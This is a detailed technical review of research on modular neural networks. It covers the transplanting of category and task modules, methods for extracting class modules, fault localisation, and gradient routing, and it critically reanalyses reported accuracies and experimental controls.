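The low cut in VGG-16 is the same in all three experiments. It leaves the category module with only five layers: two convolutional layers, a ReLU after each, and a pooling layer. The cat module has 38,720 weights, including biases, about 0.03% of VGG-16's total. A single adapter layer with filters three pixels wide has nearly as many.

Each number in the cat module's output also depends on only a 6 × 6 pixel area of a picture 224 pixels wide. Long and colleagues give a rule for computing this area, called the receptive field. The first convolution covers 3 × 3 pixels, the second extends this to 5 × 5, and pooling over 2 × 2 blocks extends it to 6 × 6. A patch of fur or part of a whisker fits in that area, but an ear usually doesn't. An adapter with one-pixel filters can't enlarge the area.

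So the cat module can't contain a cat detector, or even a detector for the ear of a cat that fills the frame. Its feature map as a whole still carries plenty of information about the cat, but the layers above have to combine it. Zhang, Wu and Zhu describe low-layer filters as usually representing edges, simple textures and colours, and high-layer filters as more likely to represent large parts of objects.

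The cat module was also trained partly on images of other things. In the 2017 settings, the convolutional layers start with weights from a network trained on 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a large general collection, and are then fine-tuned on one animal. The segmenters of Long and colleagues start from ImageNet weights too. If Zhang and colleagues kept to these settings, as they say they did, the five category modules for each task were identical at first and differ only because of fine-tuning.

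The researchers made the modules less alike by randomly reordering the filters in each category module's top convolutional layer. Much of an adapter's work may therefore be putting 64 channels back in order. One layer of one-pixel filters can do this perfectly if each filter has a weight of 1 for its matching channel and 0 for the other 63. Finding that order through a frozen task module does test the training method, but it is probably easier than converting between features that two networks learned from different starting points.

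Zhang and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to replace all the category modules with the original ImageNet layers. If the results were just as good, one shared set of bottom layers would work for every animal, and the adapter would be the only part of the path specific to cats.

### The result without labels

According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, the method using no training samples beat the baseline trained on 100. This result comes from the first experiment, which Zhang and colleagues call a "toy test". They split a trained classifier after its fifth layer and inserted an adapter with filters three pixels wide between the two parts, so both parts came from the same network.

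A perfect adapter exists in this case. It passes every channel through unchanged, or restores the original order if the channels were shuffled. The adapter's ReLU doesn't alter the features, because they are never negative. The table gives the average error over the five animals, in per cent.

| Labelled pictures | One layer, task loss only | One layer, back-distillation | Three layers, task loss only | Three layers, back-distillation |
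|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.79 | 1.65 | 8.66 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 14.84 | 1.65 | 11.96 | 3.40 |
| 20 | 25.98 | 1.55 | 25.15 | 5.77 |
| 10 | 38.76 | 1.65 | 33.92 | 11.65 |
| 0 | – | 1.75 | – | 49.90 |

With one layer and no labels, the errors for the separate animals were 1.55%, 0.52%, 4.12%, 1.55% and 1.03%, almost exactly those of the original networks. The adapter had apparently learned to do nothing, or to undo the shuffle. Ordinary training with 100 labels did not reach the same solution. This is good evidence that frozen upper layers make an adapter hard to train and that back-distillation helps, but it isn't evidence about joining different networks.

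The unlabelled pictures that the method needs for scaling probably contributed little here, because both sides come from one network and should already be on nearly the same scale. The only source of label information was the teacher, which had been trained on all the labels.

The small differences in the one-layer column mean nothing. Every published classification error is a multiple of 1/194, which suggests about 194 test pictures per animal. If so, the gap between 1.55% and 1.75% comes from two pictures of dogs. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per condition, with no spread over repeated runs, so only large differences deserve much weight.

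Without labels, the three-layer adapter had an error of exactly 50% for four of the five animals, which would happen if the network gave the same answer for every picture and half the test pictures were positive. Ten labelled pictures reduced the error to 11.65%, so even within a single network the method needs labels when the adapter has more than one layer.

### Moving other animals to a dog classifier

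In the second experiment, the first real transplant, Zhang and colleagues used the upper layers of the dog classifier as the task module and connected the cat, cow, horse and sheep modules to it one at a time. Each adapter had three layers of one-pixel filters, with 12,288 weights in all.

The researchers call the dog module "generic", although it had learned from a single category. They chose it because they had more training pictures of dogs and expected that network to be better trained. Yet the dog classifier had the highest error of the five.

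With 100 labelled pictures, back-distillation had an average error of 7.09%, roughly half the 15.72% from training on the task loss alone. With 50, the errors were 11.98% and 19.07%. With 10, they were nearly equal, at 38.66% and 39.31%, a difference of about 5 pictures out of 776. For cows, back-distillation with 10 labels was worse than training on the task loss alone, at 42.27% against 37.63%.

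There is no zero-label result for this transplant, so these experiments don't directly support the claim that the method can add a new category to another network's classifier without labels. The three-layer adapter failed without labels even when both sides came from the same network, so it would be surprising if it worked here.

The original classifiers for these four animals had an average error of 1.2%. The transplanted versions made about six times as many mistakes with 100 labels. Here the modular design helps to narrow down the source of the extra mistakes. The teacher and the transplant net share the same frozen category module, and the teacher performs well, so the module can't have lost the information needed to recognise the animal. The extra mistakes must come from the adapter, the dog module or a mismatch between them. The error rates can't distinguish between these causes, and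 Zhang and colleagues didn't try to.

A separate error rate for dogs would have been especially informative, but Zhang and colleagues don't give one. The negative test pictures presumably included dogs, and one would expect the transplant to fail most often on them. An adapter with one-pixel filters mixes channels in the same way at every point of the picture, so it can't supply any knowledge of what a cat's body looks like. The dog module must therefore do most of the recognising, using textures and edges that the adapter has converted into a form it can use. It then has to accept cats and reject dogs, the reverse of what it learned.

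Zhang and colleagues mention this experiment in their 2019 extended abstract but give results only for the other two, possibly for lack of space. Someone who reads only that short paper will see the 1.75% result and the segmentation results but not the results of this experiment, which were the weakest of the three.

### Segmentation with the dog network's upper layers

The third experiment repeats the transplant for segmentation, using an adapter with just one layer of one-pixel filters. It gives the best evidence for the method. The table shows the average percentage of pixels labeled correctly for the four animals.

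| Labelled pictures | Task loss only | Ordinary distillation | Back-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.63 | 78.35 | 87.97 |
| 50 | 75.34 | 76.01 | 87.30 |
| 20 | 75.15 | 75.04 | 86.66 |
| 10 | 74.99 | 75.09 | 85.32 |

Long and colleagues note that about three quarters of the labels in their PASCAL data are background. A network that labeled every pixel as background would therefore score about 75% without identifying any animals, so the baseline scores are less impressive than they look.

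Several baselines seem to have labelled nearly everything as background. For horses, the score of 76.83% appears three times: for training on the task loss with 20 labels, for the same method with 50, and for ordinary distillation with 10. A match to the second decimal is unlikely if the networks had learned different things from different pictures, but expected if they labelled everything as background. With 50 or 100 labels, some baselines scored a few points higher.

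The scores are better judged against the range from a floor of roughly 75% to the original networks' 95%. Back-distillation covers about half of that range with 10 labels and about two thirds with 100, a large gain over the baselines, which barely rose above the floor. The gain comes from joining parts of two different networks, although the two probably share an ancestor.

Pixel accuracy still makes the result look better than it is. If a cat fills 25 of 100 pixels, a network that finds 13 of them and labels all the background correctly has an accuracy of 88%, even though it misses nearly half the cat. Long and colleagues' standard measure, *mean intersection over union*, is stricter. For each label, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number given that label by the network, the true outline or both, and then averages over the labels. Here the score would be 52% for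 the cat and 86% for the background, or 69% on average. A network that called everything background would get 37.5%. Zhang and colleagues report only pixel accuracy, so we can't tell how good the outlines were.

It's hard to say why segmentation worked with 10 labels when classification didn't, because the two experiments differed in both the type of label and the number of adapter layers. A segmentation picture labels every pixel, so 10 of them contain far more information than 10 yes-or-no answers. The segmentation adapter also had one layer instead of three, and matching pseudo-gradients is much easier with one.

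### A task module with wider training

Task modules are supposed to serve many categories, so using one from a dog network is a limited test of the design. In the longer December 2018 version, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a task module trained on dissimilar categories as well as mammals. Classification was better with this module than with the dog module, but segmentation was worse.

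They suggest that training on very different objects sometimes gives a task module more general and robust features, but may also make it ignore details of mammals. That would fit the two tasks, because segmentation needs fine detail that classification can do without. But the new module was also trained on more kinds of mammal than the dog module was, so the improvement in classification might come from the extra mammals rather than the dissimilar categories. In either case, how well a task module works on an animal it wasn't trained on depends on its training categories, which a label like "segmentation module" doesn't specify.

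Each test used only one category module, one adapter and one task module. A network that combined the cat and horse paths might not reliably identify which animal is in a picture, because the paths' adapters were trained separately and nothing ensures that a score of 3 means the same on both.

### No test of whether people can understand the network

None of the three experiments measures interpretability. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the network's behaviour or find a fault in it, with or without the module labels. They didn't switch off parts of a module to see which abilities disappeared, or check what any category module, task module or adapter encodes. Their plots of responses near the output don't show what the units represent.

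The lead author already had two suitable measures of how clearly a filter represents a part of an animal. The 2017 paper by Zhang, Wu and Zhu describes both and applies them to VGG-16 networks for the same five mammals, plus birds. The first measure compares the places where a filter responds most strongly with hand-drawn outlines of parts such as the head or legs. A filter matches a part in a picture if the two areas overlap by more than 20% of their combined area. Its score is the share of pictures in which it matches the part it matches most often.

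The second measure is how much the distance between the point of a filter's strongest response and a landmark, such as the head, varies between pictures. If a filter always responds to the same shoulder, that distance should stay fairly steady.

The filters in ordinary VGG-16 networks scored 0.495 on average on the first measure, compared with 0.770 in networks with an extra training loss that pushes each filter towards one part of one category. The extra training loss also lowered classification accuracy from 98.66% to 95.39%. The transplanting papers lack this kind of evidence, which includes a definition of interpretability, a comparison with an ordinary network, and a measurement of the accuracy given up.

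Zhang, Wu and Zhu measured filters in the top convolutional layer, where they expected to find parts of objects. In a transplant net, the same measures would have covered the task module, which contains that layer. This is awkward for the design, because if any filter in the cat classifier responds to a cat's head, it is probably in the part that came from the dog network and not in the cat module.

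## Extracting and copying category modules from trained networks

Zhang and colleagues took each category module from a network that had learned a single animal. Most classifiers learn many classes at once, and since 2020 several groups of software engineers have tried to cut such networks into one part per class, with repairs in mind from the start. Qi, Gao and Sun (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, note that a programmer can test and fix one faulty module much more easily than a whole program, and they wanted the same for image classifiers.

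The parts these engineers extract, called *class modules*, run from the bottom of the network to the top, and each gives a yes-or-no answer for one class. A category module, by contrast, consists of the lowest layers for one animal and produces features. The nearest equivalent of a class module in a transplant net is a complete path of cat module, adapter and classifier.

### The first class modules

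Pan and Rajan started this line of work in 2020 with *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*. Engineers who want to add, remove or change one class normally have to change the training examples and retrain the whole network. Pan and Rajan argued that engineers could edit the network directly if it were divided into modules, as ordinary software is.

*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) extracts a module for a single class, such as cats, in three steps. The program first finds the section of the network responsible for that class and removes the units that serve only other classes. The remaining section can recognise cats but nothing else, so the second step restores a limited part of what the other classes use. The third step turns the result into a yes-or-no classifier. The second step affects what the label means, because a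 working "cat module" must also contain some information about other classes, such as dogs and trucks.

*What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a retrospective from Rajan's laboratory, reports that people could reuse and swap the 2020 modules without retraining and match the original network's accuracy. But the modules were as large as the network they came from, because the method sets unwanted values to zero instead of deleting them. When Qi's group ran the published code for convolutional networks, the original network classified the test pictures in 2.2 seconds, while the ten modules together took 4,542.6 seconds (about 76 minutes).

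### How CNNSplitter chooses filters

CNNSplitter, the method in the 2022 paper by Qi and colleagues, deletes whole filters. One of their networks has 13 convolutional layers with 4,224 filters in all, and sorts the small pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Since each filter can be in or out, there are 2^4,224 possible cat modules. CNNSplitter narrows the search as follows:

1. It runs training pictures of cats through the network and adds up the values in each filter's feature map. A high average total counts as a sign that the filter matters for cats. The program ranks the filters this way and puts filters of similar rank into small groups, which it keeps or drops together.
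2. It creates 100 candidate cat modules, each a string of ones and zeros that records which groups to keep. These first candidates keep more groups in layers where deleting filters badly hurts accuracy.
3. It scores the candidates and picks 50 as parents. It makes new candidates by swapping sections of the parents' strings and flipping each digit with a probability of 0.1. Then it scores those, for up to 200 generations.

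When the program deletes a filter, it also removes the matching slice from every filter in the next layer, because that slice processes the deleted filter's output channel.

Pictures of cats can't test a cat module on their own, since a module that always output "cat" would get full marks. CNNSplitter instead joins one candidate for each class into a *composed model*. Every module still produces ten scores, but the composed model takes only the cat score from the cat module, the dog score from the dog module and so on, and chooses the class with the highest. Each candidate then receives a fitness score:

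fitness = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × difference

The difference is the average *Jaccard distance* between modules. For two modules, this is the number of filters that only one of them uses, divided by the total number of different filters they use. If the cat module keeps filters 1 to 4 and the dog module keeps filters 3 to 6, only one module uses four of the six filters, so the distance is 4/6, or about 0.67.

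### GradSplitter

*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the genetic search with a gradient-based one. Its program, GradSplitter, gives each module a *mask* with one adjustable number per filter, and keeps a filter only while its number is positive. This on/off switch has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so GradSplitter uses a substitute derivative, much as back-distillation does for the ReLU. Training reduces the sum of the composed model's classification loss and a small penalty for the share of filters kept. The original network's weights don't change.

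The masks alone weren't enough, because a network masked for cats tends to give "cat" the highest score for any picture. Its output layer was trained to work with all the filters. GradSplitter therefore adds a small *head* to each module. For a ten-class network, the head has 11 units and turns the ten scores into one probability.

The researchers tested both methods on four networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on SVHN, a collection of house number photos. The table shows the averages.

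| | CNNSplitter | GradSplitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original networks | 92.66% | 92.66% |
| Accuracy of the composed models | 89.77% | 92.09% |
| Filters kept in each module | 56.76% | 36.88% |

GradSplitter's modules are smaller and lose only 0.58 points of accuracy. But a composed model contains ten modules, and running them side by side took nearly eight times as much memory as the original network.

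### Why accuracy after recombination proves little

A composed model can be accurate even if its modules aren't separate at all. Ten copies of the whole network, each with its own head, would also make an accurate composed model. GradSplitter starts with every filter in every module, and after one round of training the composed model was already about as accurate as the original.

Overlap is more informative, and CNNSplitter's modules overlap heavily, with an average distance of 0.578 between them. If two modules each kept 57% of the filters at random, they would share 0.57², or 32%, of the filters and use 82% between them, which gives a distance of 0.60. The real modules overlap slightly more than that in all four networks. The choice of filters certainly isn't random, or the composed models would have failed, and some overlap comes from layers that every module needs. But the distance gives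 no evidence that the networks already contained distinct cat and dog parts before the modules were extracted.

*Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) seems to offer better evidence. It reports testing each module from a ten-class network as a detector for every class, using sets of pictures in which half belonged to the class being detected. The module for class 0 was right 98.48% of the time on its own class and about 45% of the time on the others. The paper concludes that each module keeps only the ability to recognise its own class.

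But a perfect detector of class 0 would get almost the same scores whatever else it contained. Used as a detector of class 1, it would wrongly reject every picture of class 1, which is half the test. If the other half is spread evenly over nine classes, it would wrongly accept the one-ninth of those pictures that show class 0 and correctly reject the rest. Its score would be 8/9 of 50%, or 44.4%. The test therefore confirms that each module detects its intended class, but not whether it also holds features for other classes.

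### Mixing modules from different networks

Qi and colleagues also used GradSplitter to build classifiers from modules of different networks. They trained ten networks on uneven samples of the same data, so that each was good at different classes, and picked the best module for each class. In one case, the composed model had an accuracy of 86.26%, compared with 81.01% for the best single network. The average gain over 14 such comparisons was 5.18 percentage points. The researchers caution that the gain may disappear if the networks learned from similar data. They compared the composed model only with the best single network. Averaging the outputs of all ten networks would have been a harder test, since that also draws on all ten samples.

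Modules did less well on new tasks. Each new task had two classes, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, such as cats and the digit 8. On average, composed models were 2.46 points less accurate than networks trained from scratch. The tasks were so easy that the networks trained from scratch were wrong on only about 0.2% of pictures, and the composed models made roughly twelve times as many mistakes. For cats and the digit 8, the composed model's accuracy was 84.18%, compared with 99.07% for a network trained from scratch in about two and a half minutes.

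The researchers' likely explanation is that the cat module had never processed a house number. It had learned to tell cats from nine other kinds of object, and that ability didn't fully extend to house numbers. The same problem could affect a transplant net, because the label "cat module" doesn't include which objects the network learned to distinguish from cats.

### Patching a weak class

In the experiment that comes closest to a repair, researchers used a module from a strong network to improve a weak one. They built 90 weak networks, some too small, some stopped too early in training, and some that had memorised their training pictures. In the CIFAR version, each weak network recognised nine classes that the strong network couldn't, such as apples and camels, and one that it could, such as cats. The strong network therefore couldn't simply replace the weak one.

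To apply the patch, they ran the strong network's cat module alongside the weak network, put both sets of scores on a common scale, and replaced the weak network's cat score with the module's. They measured *precision*, the share of pictures labelled "cat" that show cats, and *recall*, the share of cat pictures that the network labels "cat". GradSplitter's patches raised precision by an average of 17.13 points and recall by 4.95. Accuracy on the other classes also rose by an average of 1.85 points, improving in 83 of the 90 networks.

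The researchers report averages for 12 groups of networks. Recall rose overall but fell in seven of the groups. Nearly all of the gain came from four groups whose networks had stopped training too early. In the other eight, recall fell by about 1.3 points on average. A patch that just made the network output "cat" less often would also raise precision, lower recall and help the other classes. The patches probably did more than that, because the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, rose in all 12 groups.

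The builders learned from ordinary test scores that the weak network was bad at cats, and they didn't need to find the part of it that handles cats to patch it. The faulty filters are still there and still affect the other nine scores. The patch is useful evidence that swapping in a class module's output can improve the answer for one class, but it doesn't show that modules help anyone understand a fault.

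### Training networks to come apart

If ordinary training leaves classes mixed together in a network, engineers can try to separate them during training. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) added two goals from software engineering to the training loss. High cohesion means that pictures of one class use the same filters each time, and low coupling means that different classes use different filters.

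In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) criticised the earlier methods for leaving too much overlap. They also found that modules from *Modularizing while Training* lost more than 40% of their accuracy when combined without further training. Their own method, MODA, treats each layer's activations as a list of numbers and compares lists by cosine similarity. It rewards similar lists for two cats and dissimilar lists for a cat and a dog. The similarity is 1 for lists with the same pattern, such as (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8), and 0 for lists with no active unit in common, such as (3, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 0). A third term in the training objective pushes activations towards zero, so that each class uses few units.

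The best modules averaged 2.1% of the original network's size and overlapped by 1.4%, while the network kept its accuracy. When Ngo and colleagues replaced weak modules with ones from stronger networks, accuracy on the target class rose by 12.04 points on average and accuracy on other classes by 3.52. They report gains of 0.91 and 1.99 points for CNNSplitter.

These are the best results for replaceable class modules, and they come from networks trained to be divisible. MODA shows that a classifier can have nearly separate parts, but this is no reason to expect them in networks trained the usual way, like those Zhang and colleagues cut up. Even MODA's modules share many units in the early layers, though fewer in the later ones. The category modules in the transplanting experiments contain only early layers.

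In *NeMo*, Bi, Qi and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to Transformers by dividing individual neurons between the classes. They explain that the earlier unit of division didn't fit because a vision Transformer may have only 96 attention heads, the components that relate one patch of a picture to another, spread over 12 layers. Ten modules with no overlap would get about ten heads each, which would leave some layers empty. Across two Transformers and four convolutional networks, NeMo's modules were on average 1.72 points more accurate and 58.10% smaller than those from *Modularizing while Training*.

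In Rossigneux and Haroun's networks, blocks of neurons compete for each image, and the winner depends on how strongly each block responds, not on class labels.

### Copying parts without splitting by class

*Partial Network Cloning* (2023) describes a way to copy a component from a source network into a target network. The method searches for the component that handles the wanted classes and for the best place to insert it. It doesn't change the target's weights, so engineers can remove the copy to restore the original network exactly.

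The experiments used four image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to Tiny-ImageNet. They compared cloning with an ensemble of the two networks, training on all the data together, and continual learning. Cloning worked better when the copied part covered fewer classes, and the paper recommends it for adding a minor function to a closely related network.

Removal works because the old weights were never changed, which is also why a transplant net keeps its old abilities. It would work equally well for a component that no one understood. However, it works only for abilities that were copied in. If a target network learned to recognise cats in its original training, there is no inserted part to remove.

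*Deep Model Reassembly* (2022) cut trained networks of different designs into blocks of layers and searched for a good combination without training each candidate. One reassembled network exceeded 78% accuracy on ImageNet with all its blocks frozen, and fine-tuning raised this further. This was a far more demanding test of joining frozen parts than Zhang and colleagues attempted. The result is strong evidence that parts of trained networks can be swapped, but it gives no evidence that the parts are easier to understand, because the blocks were chosen for how well they work together and have no labels such as "cat" or "segmentation".

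In *Factorizing Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Yang, Ye and Wang (2022) divide a trained network into one network per task, each made of a common module that all the tasks share and a module for its own task. They report good performance on the separate tasks and in combined networks assembled without fine-tuning, and they claim "much better interpretability". The division does help a person locate a fault, which is probably in the common module if it appears in every task and in a task's own module if it appears only in that task.

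### Finding the part behind a fault

The same reasoning should work better in a transplant net, where every result depends on both a category and a task, so errors can be compared across a grid of paths that an ordinary network lacks. If the net misses black cats in both classification and segmentation, the cat module is the most likely cause. If it draws poor outlines around the legs of every animal, the most likely cause is the segmenter. If only the segmentation of cats goes wrong, the first part to check is the adapter between the cat module and the segmenter.

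No one seems to have tried this on a transplant net, and it can mislead. If the builders of the two cat adapters trained them on the same unrepresentative pictures, the adapters could share a fault that would look like a fault in the cat module. The method also traces faults only to whole modules, so it doesn't show why the cat module misses black cats.

*The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) argues more broadly that when a network has an isolated pathway for each class, people can trace systematic errors by auditing which pathways are active. If the network labeled a photograph of a dog as a cat, the audit would show that the cat pathway responded, but people could already infer most of that from the wrong answer.

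The most direct test of whether a fault can be traced to one part of a network used an ordinary network. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), researchers split ResNet18, a standard image classifier, into an encoder, which produces features, and a head, which turns them into a class. They used a vision-language model, which relates pictures to words, to attribute each mistake to the encoder or the head. To check the method, they randomised the weights of a few neurons in the encoder. The method then attributed 4,271 mistakes to the encoder and 405 to the head.

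That is a good result, and perhaps a little better than it looks, because the undamaged network already made 163 mistakes and some of those may have come from the head. The researchers call the method "not perfect" and left locating errors more precisely, layer by layer, for later work. The method only required dividing the network into two parts, which didn't have to come from different networks or be named after animals.

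Other methods can locate faults without modules. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) describes one that compares a faulty network with a clean version of it. The method measures how much each unit contributes to the output in both versions, finds the layer and then the units where the contributions differ most, and traces the difference to single weights. In one example, an attacker had altered a network so that it classified other pictures as a certain fish. The method locates a fault far more precisely than identifying the classification module as its source would, but it requires a clean copy of the network, which builders often won't have.

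### Why finding the part may not be enough

Knowing exactly where a network is damaged doesn't guarantee that it can be repaired. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test on a classifier of 12 breeds whose last two layers had been trained on photographs with wrong names. The task was to repair the network by editing its weights, given the damaged weights, the list of wrong names and a full description of the faulty training. Five of 10 repairs passed a hidden test after half a round of faulty training, but only 1 did after eight rounds.

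Early on, most of the damage was a uniform shift in each row of weights, which is easy to undo. Later it spread into the hidden units. Many of the damaged networks could still be repaired. Three programs, run on all of them, together fixed 9 of the 10 least damaged networks and 3 of the 10 most damaged. So the difficulty was in working out what to change inside a part already known to be faulty, and a module's label doesn't help with that.

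Replacing a module avoids the need to understand it, but the new module has to work with the old ones. In a small test reported in *EMO* (2026), researchers took 32 of the 128 experts out of a mixture-of-experts language model, trained them further and put them back. The full model improved, but didn't do as well as the 32 experts on their own.

In a transplant net, this problem would affect the adapters. Suppose the builders of a net with 20 categories and 5 tasks replace a faulty segmenter. This could improve segmentation for every animal, but the 20 adapters that feed the segmenter were fitted to the old one and would probably need retraining. A new cat module would need up to 5 new adapters. An adapter is the only part that builders can replace without disturbing any other.

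## Whether a module does only the job it is named for

Anyone who traces a fault to "the cat module" and replaces it is relying on the module's name, which shows only where the module came from. Researchers have tested whether similar labels were accurate in other networks, where each part had its own wiring, its own training data or a named step in a chain of reasoning. Apparently no one has tested this in a transplant net.

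### Separate wiring

Béna and Goodman built a very small network of two modules that could easily divide a job. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The network must output one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The efficient solution is for each module to recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit, odd or even. The modules are recurrent, so the units in each one feed into each other over several time steps, and a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules is present.

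In the main experiment of their 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman gave each module 25 units, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction. At p = 0.1, about 62 of these exist, and Q, the measure of structural modularity, is about 0.41 out of a possible 0.5. Networks with Q above 0.4, which most people would call very modular, showed only weak functional specialisation. Specialisation rose steeply only when the modules were almost disconnected.

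The researchers used three measures to check whether each module does only the job it is named for. In probing, they froze the network and trained a small new network to identify each digit from one module's activity. In ablation, they trained a reader on both modules together and then switched one module off. For the third measure, they kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and calculated how similar a module's activity remained. All three measures showed the same trend, so the weak specialisation probably isn't an artefact of one bad measure.

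In their 2021 preprint, Béna and Goodman turned each measure into a score between −1 and 1. They subtracted a module's result for the other digit from its result for its own digit, then divided by the sum of the two. If a reader could identify the module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 60%, the score would be (90 − 60) / (90 + 60) = 0.2. These modules had 100 units each, and two of the three measures differed from the later ones. On two measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, leaving fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction, still far more than two modules need to exchange one bit.

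In the 2025 experiments, specialisation was higher when each module received only its own digit, when units or connections were scarce, and when the modules' output had to pass through a layer of only five units. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much lower and appeared mainly when the modules were so small that neither could recognise both digits on its own. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because a module with information about one digit then had a lot of information about the other.

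Category modules are trained separately and have no direct connections to each other, so information can't leak from a horse module into a cat module. Such leakage is the main cause of weak specialisation in the two-digit network.

But separate training also removes the reason to specialise. In the two-digit network, each module can ignore one digit because the other module processes it. A cat network has no such partner, so it has to learn whatever separates cats from other things, including features of those things. Every category module also receives the whole picture, as in the version where specialisation was much lower, and cats and horses both have fur, legs and eyes. So perfect separation in the wiring is weak evidence that a cat module's features are specific to cats.

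### Separate training data

An experiment in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) is more directly relevant to modules trained separately. It used an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The encoder turned each MNIST digit into 32 numbers, and the decoder tried to redraw the digit from them. In one version, the researchers trained the encoder only on the digits 5 to 9. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new decoder to redraw all ten digits from half of the 32 numbers.

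The encoder was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, but its average error per pixel was 0.08 both for those digits and for the digits 0 to 4, probably because all digits consist of similar strokes. The name "5–9 module" would therefore accurately describe its training data, but not the range of digits it is useful for.

The result changed when the researchers added an *L1 penalty*, a term in the loss that grows with the size of the encoded numbers and so discourages the encoder from keeping unneeded information. The table gives the fresh decoder's errors under several kinds of training.

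| How the encoder learned | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| From 5–9 only, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| From 5–9 only, with an L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| From all digits, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| From all digits, with gradient routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| From all digits, with gradient routing but no penalties, and two separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |

*Gradient routing* is a way to choose, during training, what each part of a network learns. The encoder processes every digit in the usual way, but in the backward pass, digits from 0 to 4 adjust only the top half of the encoding and digits from 5 to 9 only the bottom half. The errors in the table come from decoders that received the bottom half. With routing and penalties, the decoder drew nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so the bottom half contained almost no information about those digits.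 Routing to two separate decoders without penalties left that information in the bottom half.

Choosing the training data, or even which data could adjust which part, was therefore not enough to separate the digits in this experiment. Training also had to push the encoder to discard other information. Cloud and colleagues call the separation "unnatural" and say it took a specific set-up and heavy penalties. They also divided the features of a larger image classifier into two halves, each for 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. That worked too, but it significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

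Zhang and colleagues describe no such penalty for category modules. Redrawing a digit requires more detail than recognising one, so a classifier might discard more detail than an autoencoder. However, it would probably discard most of it in its upper layers, and the category modules in the transplanting experiments are only five layers deep.

The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by Dobs and colleagues, described in *A tale of two lexica*. They trained two networks of the same design, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each network was worse than the other at the task it wasn't trained on, so training on one kind of picture can make features less useful for another. But telling faces apart is a very different job from telling a chair from a car, and there's less reason to expect such a gap between cats and horses.

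Separate modules can also learn about each other's subject from mislabelled or mixed data. Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories, with one expert for stories about trees and forests and another for everything else. Deleting the tree expert made the model worse at tree stories only if every tree story in the training data had a label. Otherwise the unlabelled ones went to the other expert, which learned about trees from them. The cat networks of Zhang and colleagues also learn about other categories, by design, because pictures of those categories serve as negative examples.

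Gradient routing dealt with this problem better because all parts of the model stay active while it learns. Features that formed in the assigned part could then help with related unlabelled examples, so other parts had less need to learn them. In a larger language model, the researchers assigned 20 words about virology to a few units in each of eight layers. When they deleted those units, the loss rose by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two examples of the biology text, the increases fell to 0.18 and 0.03 respectively.

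Those units did contain something particular to biology that a little retraining couldn't restore. But at first, deleting them harmed the model's performance on ordinary text even more than on biology, so the rest of the model also depended on them for other things. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning.

### Modules with a role in an argument

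Some modules have names that describe an operation, which makes the names easier to check. A *neural module network* answers a question by running a short program whose steps are modules such as "find", "filter" or "count". To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs and counts them, selects the black ones and counts those, then compares the two numbers. People hoped the program would show how the network had reached its answer.

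*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checks step by step whether each module does only the job it is named for. The network receives two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true. An object detector first proposes boxes around things in the photographs. The "find" and "filter" modules then give each box a probability. After "find dogs", every box around a dog should have a high probability and every other box a low one.

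For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The researchers counted a box as selected if the module gave it a probability above 0.5, and as a match if its overlap with a hand-drawn box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area. They measured agreement with an F1-score, which is 1 when agreement is perfect. The best possible score was 0.89 because the detector misses some objects.

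| Version of the network | Correct answers | Agreement of modules with their names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with extra training for "find" and "filter" | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with extra training and words cut off from their context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

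In the most accurate version of the modular network, the modules hardly did the jobs they were named for. The researchers supplied the correct program for every sentence, so misunderstanding the sentence's structure did not cause the errors.

Part of the failure came from the flexible counting module, which received the visual features of the objects along with the probabilities and so could learn to find the objects itself. In one case it correctly counted three objects although "find" had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. Training rewarded only the final answer, so it did little to improve "find". A simpler counting module received only the probabilities and the positions of the boxes, so it couldn't take over the job of "find".

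The "find" module also sometimes did the job of "filter". For the phrase "red car", the program should find all the cars and then keep the red ones. But the network represents each word by numbers that also reflect the words around it, so its numbers for "car" can include "red". The "find" module can then select only red cars, so "filter" has nothing left to remove. When the researchers asked for llamas in a sentence about eating, "find" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating.

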